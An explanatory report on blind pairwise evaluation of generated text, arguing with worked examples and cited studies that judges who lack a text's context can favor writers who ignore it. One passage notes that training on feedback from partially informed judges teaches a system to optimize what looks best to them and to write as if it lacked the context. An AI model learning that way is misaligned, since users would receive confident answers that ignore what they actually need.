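# Blind pairwise evaluation of generated text and how it can favor text that ignores its context

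## What blind pairwise evaluation hides from the judge

In pairwise evaluation, a judge reads two texts written for the same task and picks the better one, to find out which of two writers or text-generating systems does the task better. The judge may be an ordinary user, an expert in the field or a language model (a model judge). In the blind form, the organizers first remove any label that says who or what wrote each text. Developers of AI systems rely heavily on the method, but it long predates those systems. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out a theory of measurement by paired comparison in 1927, and a teacher who compares two unsigned essays to pick the better one is also using the method.

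A typical evaluation starts with a task, such as answering a question or drafting a report. The organizers collect one text from each of two systems, remove the labels, and put the texts in random order, because some judges, such as language models, can favor a text for its position. The judge reads both texts and picks one or, in many evaluations, can declare a tie. The organizers repeat this over many tasks, then match the choices to the systems and count them.

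The best-known example is a public website that ranks chatbots, once called Chatbot Arena and now Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one or presses a button marked "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Other evaluations use far fewer judges and require much more work from each. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabeled spreadsheets, slide decks and reports from their own occupations, and a comparison took over an hour on average.

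The usual result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred a system's text, but papers differ in how they count ties. Patwardhan and colleagues gave 47.6% as their headline figure for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in their 2025 test against human professionals. That figure includes ties, though the paper's cost calculations count only outright wins. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) does not count ties as wins. In that paper, a specialist medical system won 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 on accuracy and still won more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the judges must have had no preference in more than a tenth of cases.

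### From choices to a ranking

To compare many systems, organizers usually rank them by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, to the judges' choices. The model gives each system a score and sets the probability that system A beats system B at 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a system with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

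In its basic form, LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, needs only three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry method works well only under several key assumptions. The method arguably also assumes that the judges were in a position to know which text was better. If they were not, no statistical analysis of those three columns can correct the ranking.

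Chiang and colleagues argue that asking for a choice is more practical than asking for a score, because anyone can say which of two answers they like more, but it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. There is some evidence that comparisons also give steadier results. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways and agreed with one another more when comparing than when scoring in 14 of 15 groups of judgments. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports a similar advantage for model judges. A scale built from comparisons made by five models matched people's emotional ratings of news items better than direct scores did, by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

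However, comparing texts can make judgments less reliable. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models to choose between pairs of chatbot answers, then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering and asked again. The models reversed their verdict in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when they scored each answer separately. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the models declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of comparisons, but gave both answers the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases when scoring them separately. The models were modest by current standards, and people may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that a judge asked to find a difference between two texts will tend to find one, even if that difference doesn't matter.

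### The source and the context

An evaluation can hide both the source of a text and its context from the judges, and the two are largely unrelated. The source is the person or system that wrote the text. The context is everything outside the text that affects how good it is for its purpose.

What counts as context depends on the task. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) lists the original document for a summary, the foreign-language text for a translation, and the conversation so far for a reply. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) includes facts about the person asking, such as their expertise or where they live, and about what they want, such as the answer's length or intended audience. An organization's house rules are also context. Ito and colleagues define pairwise evaluation as ranking two texts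 given a context. They also describe methods that evaluate the text alone, which can be reasonable for a quality like fluency.

For example, suppose Maria emails a colleague: "Thursday's meeting is on. Can you send me the survey slides by Wednesday so I can prepare?" Two weeks earlier, in another thread, they had found that one regional office had counted some responses twice, and they had agreed to leave out the regional figures until someone corrected them. Her colleague could reply in two ways.

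- **First reply:** "Of course! You'll have the full deck by noon on Wednesday, with the overall results, the breakdown by region and a short summary up front. Let me know if anything else would help."
- **Second reply:** "Will do, by Wednesday noon. No regional slides, as agreed."

A judge who sees Maria's message and the two replies, but not the earlier thread, may well find the first reply warmer and more complete. The second is brusque and leaves something out for no reason the judge can see. Maria would prefer the second, because the first promises her figures that she and the person replying know are wrong.

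A source-blind judge does not know who wrote the replies. A context-blind judge has not seen the earlier thread, which contains the information needed to choose between the replies. A judge who sees only Maria's latest message is therefore still context-blind. An informed judge has seen the thread, and may or may not be source-blind. The table gives an everyday example of each combination.

| | Context shown | Context hidden |
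|---|---|---|
| **Source hidden** | A teacher who set the question picks the better of two essays that carry numbers instead of names. | A stranger picks the better of two unsigned replies to Maria without seeing the earlier thread. |
| **Source shown** | A manager chooses between drafts by two named members of staff, for a client the manager knows well. | A friend compares your cover letter with a chatbot's, knowing which is which, but has not seen the job advertisement. |

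Organizers deliberately hide the source of each text because a name can sway the judge, but they more often leave out context by oversight. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, point out that the standard templates for model judges have spaces for the user's request, the answer and sometimes a grading guide, but not for the standing instructions and policies that the system under test was supposed to follow.

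Judges can see the context of a text without knowing its source. The experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' test received the client's request and its reference files along with the unlabeled work. Current evaluations with model judges can work the same way. Under the instructions reproduced in *WorkFactory* (2026), the judge isn't told the identities of the two systems and must not guess them from style or filenames, but it must use the original task and all the reference files.

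On Arena, the visitor who asks the question also judges the answers. Arena tells voters in *How It Works* to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which the person who asked is best placed to judge. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not count toward the public ranking. Arena thus hides the source of the answers and relies on the visitor to know the context. This works only when the voter is the person who asked the question. A stranger judging the same pair without the model names would also not know why the question was asked.

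### What papers mean by "blind"

The word "blind" can mislead readers because papers use it in two senses. Patwardhan and colleagues call comparisons "blinded" when the work carries no labels. Kumar and colleagues use "blind judge" for a judge who sees the output without the material the output had to respect. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) also uses "blind" for missing context. There, a model answered questions after seeing responses attributed to other people, and the blind judges rated its answers without seeing those responses.

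"Blind" can also mean judging without a reference answer, a text certified as correct that a judge can check other answers against. The word appears to have this meaning in the title of *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on building substitute references for machine translation. But a judge without a reference answer may still have the context. A judge can read Maria's whole correspondence and choose well between the two replies without a reference reply to compare them with. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* treats the two separately, since both its blind and its informed judges rated the model's answers without seeing the correct answer. A reference also cannot always replace the context. For news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference summary was no substitute for the article.

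Even within one paper, the information withheld from a "blind" judge can vary. Kumar and colleagues gave their blind judge the question for one dataset, but in some experiments on others they did not even give it the task. The word "blind" in a title or methods section therefore tells readers very little, and a list of what the judge received is more useful. From here on, this report uses "source-blind" and "context-blind" for the two main senses.

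### Writers who lack the context and writers who ignore it

The same distinction applies to whoever wrote the texts. A context-aware generator is a person or system that has the context and uses it, like the author of the second reply to Maria. A context-naive generator lacks the context or doesn't use it.

That last definition covers two different failings. One email assistant might promise the regional slides because it had no access to the earlier thread, and so had no information about the faulty figures. Another might have access to the thread and promise the slides anyway. Maria gets the same bad reply from both, but the first assistant needs access to the thread, while the second needs better instructions or replacing.

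Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of withholding context by cutting their task descriptions to 42% of their original length on average, omitting details such as where to find particular data in the files. Expert judges rated GPT-5's work lower as a result. Kumar and colleagues gave two models a set of questions with and without background material. The models answered 32% and 45% of the questions correctly without it, and 93% and 95% with all of it. A system's poor results may therefore reflect missing context rather than poor ability.

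The experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study complained that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often ignored the reference data they were given. Kumar and colleagues describe a case of this kind in more detail. Someone wanted to know what people typically pay to build another story onto their home. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they did not contain enough information to work out the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A model judge that saw only the answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong, but flagged the error once it could read the passages. Without them, the answer sounded careful, and the judge could not tell that the system had overlooked the price range.

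That judge was examining one text at a time. In a pairwise evaluation, the judge would compare the careless answer with another, which might be better in a way the judge could not see. Malaviya and colleagues tested three setups, in which neither the writer nor the judge had the context, only the judge had it, or both did. They did not test a writer who had the context with a judge who did not, which is the situation of the person who wrote the second reply to Maria.

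Such a judge may pick the first reply and others like it. Over a few hundred emails, the assistant that has less context or makes less use of it could then get the higher win rate, which would look the same as one earned by better writing. A company that relied on that win rate would choose the assistant that sends Maria the regional slides.

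## Why a judge without the context can prefer the text that ignores it

Even a careful judge who isn't easily charmed can pick the warm but wrong reply to Maria. An ideal judge would know how likely every possible situation is and how good each text would be in each of them. If that judge sees the request but not the context, the text that ignores the context can still win. This follows from a short argument in decision theory.

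### The argument

Let U(y, c) be the value of text y in context c. The judge sees the request z but not the context, and the same request could come from several contexts. A sensible judge therefore scores each text by its average value across those contexts, weighted by how likely each one is given the request. This score is E[U(y, C) | z], where C is the unknown context.

A context-naive generator sees only the request, as the judge does. The best it can do is write the text with the highest average value across the possible contexts. The judge scores text by that same average, so it gives this text the highest score. A context-aware generator writes the text that is best in the actual context, but under this judge that text can at most tie with the context-naive one.

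The ranking reverses when the texts are scored by their true value. The context-aware generator picks the best text for each context, so its text is worth E[max U(y, C) | z] on average. The best naive text is worth max E[U(y, C) | z]. The first value is never lower, because a writer who knows the context can always write what they would have written without it. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information. It is the most anyone should pay to learn the context before writing, and it is also what an organization loses on average if it adopts the naive generator because it won the blind comparisons.

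In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe almost the same model of a judge. A user has an intent that the prompt only partly specifies, and the person comparing two answers infers a range of possible intents from the prompt. Pitis and colleagues score an answer by its expected value over those intents, and suggest that an ideal judge would do the same. They also borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "non-basic" if some change of circumstances could overturn it. In their view, many comparisons of chatbot answers, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it.

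The argument matters more if developers also use the judges' choices to train a system. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that training on feedback from people who see only part of a situation favors whatever looks best to them. In the model above, a text by someone who never read the context looks best to the judges, so a system that has the context would learn to write as if it didn't have it.

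### An example with three audiences

Suppose a human resources manager asks for a page explaining the company's new leave policy. The page could be for employees, line managers or payroll staff, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The context-aware writer knows which group the page is for, while the context-naive writer and the judge see only the request.

A page tailored to one audience is worth 10 to that audience and 2 to each of the other two, who would have to search it for the little that concerns them. A general page is worth 6 to everyone. The judge therefore gives the employees' page a score of 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 2 = 5.2, the managers' page 4.8 and the payroll page 4.0. The general page gets 6, so the judge prefers it to each of the tailored pages.

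In each of those comparisons, the context-aware writer's page was worth 10 points to its intended readers. Telling the judge who those readers were would alone raise the writer's win rate from 0% to 100%. Knowing the audience is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points per page.

Real judges are less consistent than this. Pitis and colleagues assume that judges choose with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry formula. If one point of value counts as one point in that formula, the general page wins about 77% of comparisons when judges don't know the context and about 2% when they do. The randomness makes the result less extreme, but the two groups of judges still favor opposite pages.

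A more serious doubt is whether judges average over possible readers at all. A judge may instead picture one reader and choose the page that suits that person. Suppose 40% of judges picture an employee, 35% a manager and 25% someone in payroll. Against the general page, the employees' page then gets 40% of the votes, the managers' page 35% and the payroll page 25%. Over many requests whose intended readers are split in the same proportions, the context-aware writer wins 34.5% of comparisons, so the general page still wins by a wide margin.

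Judges who each picture one reader can make matters worse, because they ignore how much better one page is than the other. Suppose the general page is poor and worth only 3 to everyone. A judge who averaged over readers would now prefer all three tailored pages. Judges who each picture one reader would vote as before, because 3 is still more than the 2 that a page for somebody else is worth. The general page would win about two-thirds of comparisons, even though each tailored page is worth 10 to its intended reader.

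Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyze this problem in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the judges' choices but is missing from the data used to rank the options, such as the reader a judge happens to picture. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such choices ranks the options by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average probability that an option beats another. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the votes go against mentioning it. But mentioning it has the higher average value, because it takes most users only a moment to read and could determine whether a poorer student can afford college.

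Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option. Tailored and general texts do not meet this condition, because the general page is worth the same to everyone, while a tailored page is worth 2 to some readers and 10 to others. The two rankings happen to agree anyway in the original example, but no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many the organizers collect.

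### When tailoring is a clue

A tailored page can be evidence of who its readers are. Someone who writes a page full of instructions for payroll staff may well have known that payroll staff would read it. A judge who thinks this way will give the page more credit than the judge considered so far, who ignored this evidence.

Let q be the judge's probability, after reading the page, that its writer knew the context. If the writer knew, the employees' page is in fact for employees and is worth 10. If the writer was guessing, it is worth 5.2 on average, as before. Its expected score is therefore 10q + 5.2(1 − q). The general page scores 6 whether or not its writer knew the context, so the employees' page scores higher when q is above 0.8/4.8, or about 0.17.

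| Audience | Probability | Score of the tailored page if its writer was guessing | Tailored page wins once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.40 | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| Line managers | 0.35 | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| Payroll staff | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.33 |

These thresholds are low enough that a judge who saw a 35% chance that the writer knew the audience would pick the tailored page in all three cases. This makes the argument weaker than it first appears, at least for judges willing to trust the writer. The threshold is highest for the rarest audience, so a writer who correctly serves unusual readers needs the most trust from the judge.

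The judge needs a reason to give that trust, and the best one is often the source. If the judge knew that one page came from the manager's deputy and the other from a chatbot that had received only a one-line request, q for the deputy's page would be close to 1. Organizers usually have good grounds for hiding the source, but doing so leaves a context-blind judge with only the text to go on.

The text may contain hints about its context. The second reply to Maria ends with "as agreed", which suggests that there was an agreement. But the judge can't check this, and a system with no access to the earlier thread could produce the same words. A hint is stronger evidence the less often uninformed writers produce it. Suppose the judge believes that one writer in ten knows the audience. Employees are the audience 40% of the time, so the writers who know the audience produce an employees' page that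 often. If the other writers do so only 10% of the time, then by Bayes' rule q for an employees' page rises from 0.10 to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31, and the page wins. If the others also do so 40% of the time, the page is no evidence that its writer knows the audience, so q stays at 0.10 and the general page wins. Systems that guess confidently therefore make it harder for judges to recognize the ones that know.

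An experiment suggests that model judges give some credit of this kind, but much less when they see a history that lacks the passages justifying the response. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether an assistant's response made proper use of what the user had mentioned in earlier conversations. On a sample of 50 scenarios, the judges wrongly faulted 12.4% of the correct responses when they had the full history and 20.8% when they saw only the user's last request. They faulted 67.6% when the researchers deleted the passages that justified the response and left the rest of the history in place. Deleting the same number of unrelated passages instead raised the rate from 12.4% to only 14.4%.

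A plausible explanation is that a judge who sees only the request knows something is missing and gives the writer the benefit of the doubt, while a judge who sees a seemingly complete history finds no basis for the tailoring and concludes that the assistant invented it or misapplied something else. The incomplete history would therefore lower q. A judge who had read all of Maria's recent email except the one crucial thread might be more suspicious of "as agreed" than a judge who had read only her last message. This experiment suggests that giving judges part of the context can be worse than giving them none, but its judges assessed one response at a time, so it does not show how often incomplete context would change a pairwise verdict.

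### What a better judge could not recover

A more expert judge or a stronger model would be less likely to prefer text that ignores its context, but no judge can avoid this error entirely without seeing the context.

Maria's latest message and the two replies could be word for word the same in two different situations. In one, she and her colleague agreed to leave out the regional figures. In the other, they never discussed it, and the colleague has confused her with someone else. The second reply is better if they had agreed and worse if they hadn't. A judge who sees only the message and the replies can't tell which situation applies, so any fixed choice will be wrong in one of them.

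Kumar and colleagues make this argument about model judges using the data-processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. If nothing in the judge's material distinguishes two situations, the judge cannot tell them apart by reasoning about it, however long it reasons.

They also derive a standard for how much a judge needs to see. The material is enough if any two situations that look the same to the judge call for the same verdict on every text. This requires much less than showing the judge everything. To choose between the replies to Maria, a judge needs to know about the double-counted responses and the agreement, but not the rest of the two weeks of email.

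Pitis and colleagues built a set of comparisons in which the right answer depends entirely on the context. In one, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay is better for a nutrition class and the other for a business competition. Every comparison has a second context that reverses the right answer, so without the context no one can do better than guess. One preference model, a program that predicts which text people would choose, picked the right answer 51.0% of the time without the context and 86.7% with it.

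A judge can also draw on background knowledge, though Kumar and colleagues call it partial and unreliable. Someone who has worked in human resources might know that pages about leave policy are nearly always for employees. An experienced analyst might guess that a colleague who leaves out regional figures has a reason. Kumar and colleagues tested three model judges at very different prices on spotting unsupported claims without the source documents. All three did only slightly better than chance, with nearly the same scores. They caution that this plateau among three judges does not prove a ceiling for all judges.

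Knowing more about the world helps a real judge estimate more accurately how likely each context is, which brings it closer to the ideal judge described at the start of this section. But the ideal judge still prefers the best naive text, so this knowledge does not remove the original problem either.

### Where the argument fails

The result applies to the best naive text, and most naive texts are worse. If the general page about leave were worth 4.5 to everyone instead of 6, it would lose to both the employees' page and the managers' page, even before a context-blind judge. A context-aware system can therefore beat a weaker writer in a blind evaluation despite the handicap, but its win rate would still understate its advantage.

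The best naive text can also be written for a specific audience. Suppose there are only two audiences and employees make up 80% of readers. The employees' page then scores 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 8.4, well above the general page's 6, so a naive writer should always write for employees. The context-aware writer would tie when the readers were employees and lose otherwise. Here the evaluation rewards writing for the most common reader, and an organizer who checked the winners only for vague, all-purpose texts would miss the problem.

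Malaviya and colleagues found tentative evidence that GPT-4o's default answers, written without any information about the user, may best suit people from Western cultures and with higher incomes. The evidence is tentative because a model rated how well the answers suited different kinds of users, and its ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with human ones.

The argument also fails if the request reveals the context. If the manager had asked for "a page for payroll staff", the judge and both writers would all have known the audience. Earlier messages can also reveal the context. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot replies written with and without a short profile of the user, with details such as age group, region and education. A model judge that could see the profile preferred the profile-based reply in 50.2% of cases when there had been no earlier conversation,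 but in only 39.6% after four or more exchanges. By then the conversation had probably revealed much of what the profile could add.

In other cases the context hardly matters, as when someone asks for the capital of France. Malaviya and colleagues examined 3,580 requests from five collections used to test language models and classed 27% as closed-ended, meaning that they called for a specific, concise answer. But three models all classed the same 1,881 requests, just over half, as needing further context. How exposed an evaluation is to the problem therefore depends a great deal on its mix of requests.

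Even when facts about the reader are relevant, using them may improve a text very little. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three judges who could see facts about the user compared generic replies with replies tailored to those facts. They found the tailored replies only marginally better, and for some open-source models worse. If tailoring adds almost nothing, a judge who can't see the context and prefers the generic reply makes at most a small mistake.

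Pitis and colleagues give a formula that covers both exceptions. When a judge assumes one context, the error in the judged difference between two texts is at most the error the judge would make even with the true context, plus the amount the judged difference changes between the true context and the assumed one. That change is zero if the judge guesses the context correctly or if the two contexts lead to the same judgment.

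Finally, a judge who doesn't know who the readers are may still take tailoring as a sign of quality. A page for payroll staff might include exact dates and a worked calculation, for instance, and these can suggest care. In the example, this would raise a tailored page's value to the wrong audiences. If that value were 5 instead of 2, the three tailored pages would score 7.0, 6.75 and 6.25, and all would beat the general page. The second reply to Maria is at the other extreme, because a judge can't recognize any of its strengths without the earlier thread.

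Because of these exceptions, the size of the effect has to be measured. Hong and colleagues had a model judge compare the same replies with and without access to the user's profile. The judge preferred the reply that ignored the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. More than half of that change disappeared when they gave the judge a scrambled profile instead, so the change depended mostly on the profile belonging to the user. The shift is in the direction the argument predicts, but the replies that ignored the profile still won narrowly when the judge could see it. Hiding the profile therefore exaggerated a lead that already existed.

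### Length and polish are a separate cause

Judges also have preferences unrelated to missing context. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) ran one question-answering system twice on the same questions and had a model compare the two sets of answers. The answers averaged about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a difference of 25 tokens could produce a win-rate gap of over 50%, even when the core content was similar.

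Judges can also favor a text because its wording is familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. People may have a milder form of this preference. Earlier research described in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that human judges tend to favor the answer to which a language model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Preference models learn from human choices, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that they may turn a slight human preference for a superficial feature into a strong one.

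The argument about averages does not depend on a judge's taste for length or smooth wording. The ideal judge in the leave policy example has no such taste, and picks the general page only because it is the safest choice given what the judge knows. A judge who is shown the context may still favor the longer text.

The two causes will often favor the same text. A text meant to serve every reader tends to cover more, so it is often longer, and its wording is likely to be conventional. The first reply to Maria, for instance, is much longer than the second. Judges may also rely more on their own tastes when they lack the context. Malaviya and colleagues asked people and models to explain their choices, and found that the share of reasons citing surface features such as style, tone and length was 5 to 7 percentage points smaller when the judges had the context.

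Organizers can correct for length statistically, and some widely used evaluations with model judges do. But if the general page and the tailored pages were the same length, the correction would change nothing, and the general page would still win every comparison.

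## How far verdicts change when people are given the context

Translation researchers met this problem well before chatbot rankings existed. For years they mostly had people judge single sentences in random order, partly because judging whole documents costs more. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its Chinese-to-English system had reached "human parity" on news. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the system's sentences and professional translators' sentences, and the average scores did not differ significantly.

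Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether the missing documents could explain that result. They had professional translators choose between human and machine translations from the Microsoft team's data, sometimes one sentence at a time and sometimes as whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Four translators judged adequacy, meaning how well the English expressed the Chinese original, which they could see. Others judged fluency from the English alone. Each judge compared 50 articles and 104 sentences, not counting planted items whose words were scrambled to catch careless judges.

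The experiment closely resembles the situation in the argument about averages. The machine was a context-naive generator because it translated every sentence separately, while the human translator could read the whole article. A judge who saw a single sentence had no more context than the machine did.

| Judged for | Shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
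| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Raters judging adequacy preferred the machine translation on single sentences, though by a margin that could easily be chance, and preferred the human translation on whole articles by a statistically significant margin. Excluding ties, the human translation's win rate rose from 46% to 58%. Raters judging fluency preferred the human translation in both cases. The machine translation also received a smaller share of fluency votes on whole articles than on single sentences, but the difference went to ties rather than to the human translation.

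To find out what the judges had noticed, Läubli and colleagues looked at articles where the judges were split when comparing single sentences but strongly preferred the human translation when comparing whole articles. One was a six-sentence story about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem a little odd in its own sentence, but readers need the whole story to tell that all three refer to the same app. The researchers also expected whole articles to expose wrong choices for ambiguous words, because the neighboring sentences often show which meaning is right. The human translator's connecting words also suited the flow of the article better.

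The study was small and its judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since the judges missed only 6 of 168 planted items. A bigger weakness is that each sentence-level row in the table comes from only two judges, because the researchers had to discard the sentence verdicts of four others who had already read the same sentences in full articles. In the adequacy test, the two remaining judges also judged articles, and their verdicts also shifted toward the human translator, from 50% for the machine and 41% for the human on sentences to 36% and 49% on articles. Most of that change came from one of them.

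The greater length of an article doesn't fully explain the change in verdicts. A judge with eight sentences to compare has more chances to notice which version is better, so length alone should have widened the machine's narrow lead on adequacy, but that lead disappeared when judges compared whole articles.

### Translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The best-known translation evaluations, run each year by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), now show judges whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which most judges saw several consecutive parts of a document at once, plus the video for transcribed speech and a screenshot for social media posts. They marked the errors in each part, usually a paragraph of about 100 words, and then scored it from 0 to 100. The judges scored translations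 rather than comparing them in pairs, but they had much of the context that the earlier method left out.

Human translators no longer have the lead they had in 2018. Their work reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that people judged, while Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other machine system in 14. Results varied widely by language. The human translation into Icelandic was alone in the top group, 20 points ahead of the best machine translation, but the one into Serbian was only in the fourth group. Several agencies supplied the human translations, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that their quality may vary.

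One reason for the change is that the best translation systems now work from much the same context as the human translator. The organizers first asked each language model to translate a whole document at once, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 97% and 95% of the material. The 2018 experiment is still good evidence about how people judge, but leading translation systems have largely lost the weakness it showed.

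For its 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to have judges compare competing translations with one another. It also planned to attach instructions to each item and count failures to follow them as errors, which makes part of the context an explicit requirement that judges can check. Comparing systems with human translators will be harder in this round because, according to WMT, any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or an automatic process had selected, rather than the work of an independent translator.

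### Made-up details for vague questions

For chatbots, the fullest study with human judges is by Malaviya and colleagues. Collections of chatbot requests usually record only what the user typed, so the researchers had to invent the context. They used language models to write up to ten follow-up questions for each request, with a set of plausible answers to each, and then to choose one answer per question. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up question was "Do you have hypertension?", and the answer was "Yes." For a request about baking a first pumpkin pie, the context might be that the user is vegan, has under an hour and needs to feed twelve people.

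Requests came with about nine such details on average. When 251 people checked 154 requests, majorities judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. So the judges in the main experiment had believable context, but some of the details didn't matter much.

The main experiment compared three pairs of 2024 models in the three setups already described. The models' answers stayed the same when only the judges received the made-up details, but the models wrote new answers when they received the details too. For each pair and setup, three people recruited online judged each of 100 requests, for a total of 2,700 judgments. Five models also judged all 1,881 requests that needed context. The table gives the percentage of requests won by the first-named model, then by its rival, with ties in brackets.

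| Models compared | Judges | Nobody has context | Only judges have it | Models and judges have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 (11) | 41–51 (9) | 53–33 (14) |
| | Models | 39–53 (8) | 54–46 (0) | 68–32 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 (4) | 46–36 (18) | 56–24 (20) |
| | Models | 47–47 (6) | 45–55 (1) | 75–24 (0) |
| Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 (7) | 37–50 (13) | 49–34 (16) |
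| | Models | 55–39 (6) | 47–53 (0) | 64–36 (0) |

When people judged the same answers with the context added, they still preferred the same model overall in each of the three comparisons. Two of the results hardly changed. In the third, Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9, but almost all the votes Claude lost became ties.

People changed their preferred model only when the chatbots also had the context. GPT-4o then overtook Gemini, and Gemma overtook Jamba. Because the judges were now reading different answers, these reversals reflect both how well each model used the details and how people judged the answers. An organizer who tested the models without context would have picked, in two of the three pairs, the model that people liked less when both models had details about the user.

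In the test with unchanged answers, neither model had seen the details, so neither answer was tailored to them. The small shift in verdicts is therefore not evidence against the argument about averages. Similarly, a judge who had chosen between two general pages about the leave policy would have little reason to switch after learning that the readers were payroll staff, because neither page was written for payroll staff in particular.

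In five of the six cases, more of the human comparisons also ended in ties once the judges had the context. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people had less reason to prefer one answer when both took sufficient account of the context. This explanation fits the last setup best, where both models had received the context. When only the judges had it, a tie may also mean that neither answer dealt with it.

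The human figures are rough. The researchers dropped requests on which the three judges reached no majority, and the published percentages imply that 80 to 93 requests remained in each case. GPT-4o's initial deficit to Gemini works out to 33 wins against 40, which could easily be chance. The two changes in preferred model are larger, but only slightly larger than chance could readily produce. The judges also had not made the requests themselves, so they had to imagine what would matter to someone else, such as a person with hypertension.

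The model judges reacted more strongly. Showing them the context with the same answers changed the winner for all three pairs, although Claude and Llama had started almost exactly level. They also nearly stopped declaring ties. Their instructions may explain some of this. The researchers told the models to pick the better response when there was no context, but when there was, they told them to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that took more of them into account. A model that counts satisfied conditions will usually find that one response satisfies more than the other.

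People had a similar checklist, since they had to record whether each response met each condition before giving an overall preference, but their verdicts still changed less. For either kind of judge, the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the context from the effect of checking answers against a list.

### Agreement and reasons

Context also made judges agree more often. Malaviya and colleagues measured the share of judges who gave the most common verdict on each request. Among human judges, this share was 66–71% without context, 71–75% when only the judges had it, and 74–76% when the models had it too. Only one of these increases was statistically significant, a rise of almost 9 points for Claude and Llama when both the judges and the models had context. Among model judges, context raised agreement by 3 to 11 points, and every increase was significant.

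These percentages are closer to chance than they seem. If three people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least two of them must agree, and their average agreement on this measure is 75%. If each also declares a tie one time in ten, the average is about 69%. Without context, the human judges therefore agreed about as often as people who were guessing. Five judges tossing coins would also average about 69%, and the five model judges scored between 64% and 73% without context.

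People who were given context agreed most on requests where one answer met more of the follow-up conditions than the other, with agreement between 77% and 83%. Context evidently helps judges agree when it gives them a reason to prefer one text.

Judges with the context also cited style, tone and length a little less when explaining their choices. This is encouraging, but the setup probably produced part of the drop. Model judges with context were instructed to mention the details that the winning response had handled better. People were given no such instruction, but they had just gone through the same details one by one.

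### When judges have the context and little changes

Showing judges the context is not much use if they can't record what they notice. This may have happened in Kocmi and colleagues' 2025 results, where fiction surprisingly received the highest scores. They suggest that judges who mark errors may give high scores to translations that are technically correct but lose the author's voice. Another possible reason is that the organizers selected especially hard passages for news but not for fiction.

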